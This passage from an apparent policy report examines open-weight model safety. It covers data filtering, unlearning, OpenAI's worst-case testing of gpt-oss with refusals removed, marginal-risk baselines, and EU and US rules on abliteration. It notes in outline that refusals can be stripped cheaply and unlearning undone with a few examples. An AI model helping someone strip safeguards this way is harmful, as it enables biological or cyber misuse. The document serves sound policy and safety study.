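Partial filtering may achieve very little even in biology. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data it used from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, after training both to stop refusing. The halving had no substantial effect on the biology scores, probably because scientific facts appear in many documents and a model can still learn them from half of those documents.

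In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents, and found that this reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.3. They acknowledge that information with both good and bad uses is difficult to filter, and suggest that a company with a closed model could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users the full one. An open-weight developer could similarly publish only the filtered version and keep the full one, but would have to pay for training twice.

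Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Several developers of general language models have mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

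### Unlearning after training

Developers have to filter the data before they spend millions of dollars on training, and correcting a mistake means training again. Unlearning is cheaper because it tries to suppress selected knowledge in a finished model, but it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the suppressed subject. A model that had lost the knowledge could not relearn it from so few unrelated examples.

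A developer can also suppress knowledge during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and, at intervals, trained them to predict medical text less well, using medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone to make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical research as well as an unfiltered one. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to retain, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

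This is a bigger gain than most defences of refusals have achieved, but the result covers only small models and a single subject. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in a prompt. Tse and colleagues rank it among the strongest protections available for open-weight models, but advise developers not to rely on it alone.

### Testing gpt-oss as though its refusals were gone

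Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Like other tests that rely on prompting, this gives only a lower bound on misuse. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues therefore trained gpt-oss-120b further so that it almost never refused but kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, which OpenAI also tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level.

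One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure the model's knowledge. The altered model scored above the rough expert baseline of 20%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

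| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in experts' unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

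On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model averaged about the same as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below those of o3. Neither model succeeded without hints in simulated networks, where tasks require a series of linked steps. The original gpt-oss had never refused these security tasks, so removing its refusals could not improve its results.

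The comparison with o3 concerns absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If gpt-oss was weaker than o3 even after hostile training, it was presumably below that level too. The comparison with other open-weight models indicates marginal risk, the risk added by releasing gpt-oss, because an attacker who could not get gpt-oss could download one of them instead.

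Most of the known flaws in the second comparison make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same hostile training, which might have improved them too. When they tested the released gpt-oss without browsing, on most of the biology tests at least one open-weight rival scored about as well or better. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could be, because their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and a more determined attacker could restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

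### The release decision and its outside review

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance what models could do. OpenAI considered the study, along with its assessment of likely threats and available safeguards, when deciding whether to release gpt-oss.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework, against a changing standard and without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is only partly fair, because OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods. One reviewer, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. For example, OpenAI added training on faulty laboratory procedures and separately reported the results of only removing refusals.

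METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR could not publish its account without OpenAI's approval. The most important request OpenAI did not fully meet was for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it would not reveal them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders could therefore examine most of the measurements but not the thresholds for judging them.

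### Small increases that add up

By then, marginal risk had become the usual standard for open-weight models. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that evaluators should compare a release with the alternatives people already have. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because if an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding another one denies people its benefits and protects almost nobody.

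When successive developers compare their new models only with the best one already available, each accepted release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one. As an invented example, suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.4 percentage points over that baseline, and developers accept any increase below one point. Ten releases would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by four points. If developers instead measured every release against the situation before the first one, the third would fail, because the total increase would by then be 1.2 points.

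Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* added the same warning to its discussion of marginal risk. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) go further and reject comparisons with earlier releases as a basis for publishing weights, calling this "a slippery slope". They argue that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model if the total risk proves too high, but nobody can withdraw a series of open-weight ones.

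The baseline has already risen considerably. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 completed some of Irregular's staged attacks. Irregular's tests differed from OpenAI's, so the results do not measure the change exactly. But a developer that now compares a new model with GLM-5.3 could find no marginal risk in a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss.

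The choice of baseline can also determine the result when models are compared at the same time. GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits than the models people could already download, but no better than the closed Claude Mythos 5. The comparison with open-weight models is more relevant to misuse, because only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not always say which baseline they are using.

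Competition can also weaken the absolute limit. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 AI developers with published safety frameworks took rivals' models into account when judging risk. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another company releases a "High"-level model without comparable protection, provided that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk and that OpenAI says so publicly. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could then erode gradually or collapse quickly, because one careless release gives several companies a reason to relax their safeguards at once. They add that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second model with weak safeguards can increase total harm even if it is no more capable than the first.

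Once a dangerous model is public, comparing every later release with a fixed baseline of the world before AI would block many models that add no further danger. Developers could avoid this by using the marginal comparison for ordinary releases and also publishing a limit on total capability that doesn't change when rivals release models. OpenAI's study included both kinds of comparison, but its limit was neither public nor fixed.

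### Releases and recommendations in 2026

Thinking Machines followed much of OpenAI's approach before releasing Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical and cybersecurity tasks. It also gave four outside organisations early access to the model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the release added no material risk beyond that of the open-weight models already available.

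Thinking Machines accepts that this finding is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make harmful abilities easier to use. But it ultimately argued that comparable or stronger models were already available to download and that defenders were already dealing with them. The next developer can now cite Inkling to make the same argument. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and has promised more detailed criteria for when it would stop a release.

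Few developers test this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked whether 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 met them. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The marginal comparison is therefore often weak, because even a developer that tests its own model carefully may have to compare it with rivals whose makers published no similar tests.

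Tse and colleagues, whose guidelines Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, recommend both filtering training data and running worst-case tests. They would allow an unrestricted release only if the risk remained broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including those with refusals removed. They also want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and to review periodically whether the combined effect of past releases calls for a stricter limit.

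The guidelines cite the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access, though Z.ai eventually published the full weights. By the guidelines' standard, Z.ai would also have needed to show that a GLM-5.3 without refusals posed an acceptable risk. That is hard to argue, because in Anthropic's later tests such a version carried out tasks that safeguards are supposed to block.

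## What EU and US rules ask of open-weight releases

When a company publishes the weights of a capable model, the EU's AI Act places nearly all the legal duties on that company. Someone else who removes the model's refusals, which takes only a few dollars, usually has no duties under the Act, and a website that hosts the modified model does not count as its provider. In the United States, three states regulate the largest developers, but their laws do not apply to the person who removes the refusals either, and no federal rule requires a model to have safeguards.

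### What the developer owes in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom these rules cover. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

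A language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many. The provider, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Uploading weights to a public site can count as putting a model on the EU market, even if the download is free and the developer is in China or the United States.

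Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, and their developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A research-only licence would not qualify, nor would one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Reasonable safety restrictions on use are allowed. The licence for GLM-5.3 is hard to classify because it requires a safety review, but only above a size threshold.

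The exemption also makes it risky for a developer to prohibit abliteration, because a licence with such a ban might not qualify. Under the guidelines, anyone must be free to alter the model without restrictions, and the allowance for safety terms covers how people use a model, not how they change it. A ban would do little to stop people from removing refusals.

A developer loses the exemption entirely if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ FLOP. Some very large models may stay below that line, because many use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and learns from 28 trillion tokens would need

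6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Commission can still designate such a model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the leading models improve, so an open-weight model that stays some months behind them could be more dangerous than anything available a year earlier and still not qualify on capabilities alone. However, the Commission does not accept a developer's safeguards as grounds for exempting a model from the classification.

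### What the Code expects of safeguards

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. The chapter gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. Representation editing is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended and the same reasoning clearly applies.

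Companies must also treat the ease of removing a model's safeguards as a possible source of risk. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or switches off the safeguards. Their tests must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as likely misusers could. Since hobbyists routinely remove refusals, a company that tested an open-weight model only with prompts would not meet this requirement. Its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

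If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk. This rule is hard to meet for an open-weight model, because no published defence reliably withstands every known attack. A company that follows the Code honestly would have to show that the model's risk is acceptable without its refusals, or keep the weights private. The Code does not say this explicitly, and each company sets its own risk levels, so a lenient company could still judge the risk acceptable and release the model.

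Samwald and colleagues also require monitoring after release and suggest watching software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use a model. Watching these would reveal edited versions of the model, but not how people use them privately.

Signatories to the Code must protect their unpublished weights from theft, but a model is exempt if at least one downloadable model is more capable. Each advance in open-weight models therefore exempts some closed models from the Code's security requirements. The exemption makes sense if thieves only want general capability, since they could download a better model, but it makes less sense if the closed model is unusually good at one dangerous task.

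The Code's main weakness is that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have not signed it. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the two model families that people modify most. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and can expect more requests for information, but they may show compliance in other ways.

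### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not settle who is responsible after someone modifies a model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

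Abliteration uses nowhere near that much. Arditi and colleagues could edit a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5. Llama 3 70B, a model of that size, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose that a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Then $5 buys two and a half hours, or at most

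2.5 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The threshold is about 230,000 times higher, and at the same prices a modifier would have to spend more than $1 million to reach it. The 9 × 10¹⁸ figure may itself be too high, because only training computation counts toward the threshold and abliteration involves no training.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the threshold is fixed at one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The $5 edit still used only about 1/3,700 of the computation set by the lower threshold.

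Fine-tuning also stays below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of hostile training, far more than removing refusals requires, on models originally trained on 550 billion tokens. That is 0.055% of the original amount, or about 1/600 of the threshold.

The test conflicts with the principle behind it, because removing the refusals of a model that can build exploits might change its systemic risk significantly while using almost no computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes it difficult for a regulator to argue that the one-third figure is only an indicator and that the modifier should count as a provider anyway. It describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and ties those circumstances to that figure.

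The guidelines' reasoning also supports leaving the duty with the original developer. They shift it to someone who heavily modifies a model because the developer "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". But abliteration is foreseeable, since people have done it to nearly every popular open-weight model. By this reasoning, the developer should have considered the edited version when it assessed its own release. This makes sense for prevention, because only the developer can decide not to publish the model. After release, however, a stranger who deliberately removes the safeguards has no obligations under these rules.

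A practical argument for the high threshold is the number of people a lower one would cover. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. 10a Labs found more than 1,000 accounts that had published models with their refusals removed. Treating every small modifier as a provider would also burden the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes.

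Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a computation threshold but adding a check on whether the modification introduces or increases risk. Abliteration would probably fail this check even though it takes little computation, while a company that taught a model its product catalogue would pass. It is hard to decide how much added risk should count. A security team that edits a small model for its own tests increases risk in some sense, but few people would want it to file reports with the Commission.

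Treating hobbyists as providers might achieve little. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and someone who uploads an edited model as a pastime could argue that the upload is not commercial. The provider of a modified model with systemic risk would also have to notify the Commission and carry out a full risk assessment, which would be difficult for a small company and which an anonymous uploader would probably ignore.

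### The host and the paid service

When a developer uploads a model to someone else's site, the developer, not the site, is the provider. Hugging Face therefore has no duty under the AI Act's model rules to test the edited models it hosts. The guidelines do not cover other EU laws. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires hosting sites to handle notices about illegal content, but this would help only if the model itself were illegal, and removing refusals does not make it illegal.

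A company that sells access to an edited model may face additional rules, because the AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The Act's bans apply to systems, so they normally wouldn't cover a weights file on a website but could cover a chatbot built from the same file.

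This distinction has mattered more since 2 December 2026, when bans took effect on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that national authorities enforce the bans when one company builds a system on another company's model, unless the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national regulator would therefore enforce the bans against a European business that ran an edited Qwen model, while the AI Office would still oversee Alibaba's duties for the original model.

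### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards and order a recall. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

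Recalling a model does little once people have downloaded its weights, so the Commission's powers are more useful before release. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training ends. The Commission's AI Office could then ask how the provider has tested the model with its refusals removed, before the provider releases the weights.

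Enforcement will probably begin gently. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This approach suits companies that want a long-term business in Europe, but it is weak against a company that releases a model before responding to the AI Office.

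Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to check which deadline applies to each model. The later deadline covers Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which many modified models are based on. GLM-5.3 was released later, so its developer's duties applied from the day of release.

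### State laws and the federal gap in the United States

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements:

| Law | In effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
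| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 covers published weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so offering a download instead of a hosted service does not exempt a developer. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a highly capable open-weight model could easily fall outside it. The model in the earlier example, at 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be at about one-fifteenth of SB 53's threshold. The law's fullest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

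SB 53 does not cover someone who removes a model's refusals, because it applies only to developers who themselves use the required amount of computing power to train a model. The RAISE Act's safety and reporting duties start at the same $500 million in revenue, which excludes hobbyists and small start-ups. SB 315 is similar, and its audit requirement applies to large frontier developers. None of the three requires hosting sites to check the models that other people upload.

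These laws mainly require the developers they cover to be open about their safety plans. They do not set a minimum strength for refusals or require a model to withstand editing. A company could publish a framework that ignores abliteration, though critics could point out the omission. The Illinois audits may put some pressure on companies, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. The audits would add more pressure if companies committed in their frameworks to testing open-weight models with the refusals removed.

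The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework under which major developers submit new models for safety checks before release. The framework does not cover open-source models, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports. The article also says that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Because this account is second-hand, the framework's exact wording might include some open-weight releases. If the summary is right, the checks leave out open-source models, which are the hardest to correct after release.

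Congress has paid more attention to where open-weight models come from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs consider their use a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

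These proposals address dependence on China, not missing refusals. A ban on Chinese models in government contracts would not affect a criminal who downloads an edited one. American replacements would be just as easy to edit unless their developers limited the models' capabilities before release.

### Choosing a release policy

The best argument for releasing weights openly is that it keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest case for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Openness also protects independent research. The Code partly substitutes for it by requiring companies to give outside evaluators free access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and by forbidding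 retaliation for what they publish, but the company still chooses the evaluators. The main objection to open release is that people who want to cause harm also get permanent access to the weights.

Staged release, which many experts favour, starts with restricted access and widens it as evidence of safety grows. The Code lists withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard. The delay has to be long enough for outside tests and repairs. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, twice as long as Z.ai's two-week delay. Staging only postpones the release unless some test result would stop the developer from publishing the weights.

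Under a capability threshold, developers would test a model with its refusals removed and keep the weights private if it could, for instance, reliably build working attacks on common software. This policy acts while the harm can still be prevented, and it does not depend on finding people who anonymously modify models. Its drawback is that it concentrates power by leaving the most capable models under their developers' control. The threshold is also hard to set, for the same reasons that a baseline for marginal risk is hard to choose. A fixed threshold with a public review each year would be more predictable, and opponents could challenge the reasons for changing it.

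Placing duties on platforms is practical because a regulator can find one large website more easily than a thousand uploaders. The law could require hosts to respond to notices about especially dangerous models and to verify who downloads them. The objection is that a legal duty to judge every upload would push sites to delete too much, including models that researchers need, while determined users moved to smaller sites. The case for legal duties is stronger for companies that run edited models for paying customers, because these companies have fewer models to check and more control over how the models are used.

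Making modifiers liable would place responsibility on the person who deliberately removed the safeguards, without restricting official releases. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. They also suggest keeping the original model so that investigators can compare it with the modified one. If the original refuses a request and the modified version answers it, the modification is the likely cause.

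In practice a victim would often have no one to sue. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects most hobbyists, so liability is most promising against businesses that sell edited models. Even then, a court might find that a model sold as having no refusals was not defective, because it worked as advertised. The victim of a cyberattack would also have to show that an edited model was involved, which is hard if the attacker ran it privately. Broader liability could also deter safety researchers, who have to remove refusals to measure what a model can do.

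These policies are all weaker against foreign releases. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult. A foreign developer can also explicitly exclude the EU in its terms of use. Responsibility then passes to whoever builds the model into a product for Europeans, although individuals there could still get a copy. American states face the same problem with developers in China.

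Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the hardware that runs open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Huang has the better argument for models no more capable than those already available from China, because restricting American versions would mostly send users to Chinese ones. His argument is weaker for the most capable closed models, which American companies own. Open-weight models take some months to match them, and keeping the closed models' weights private preserves that delay even if no other country adopts the same rule.
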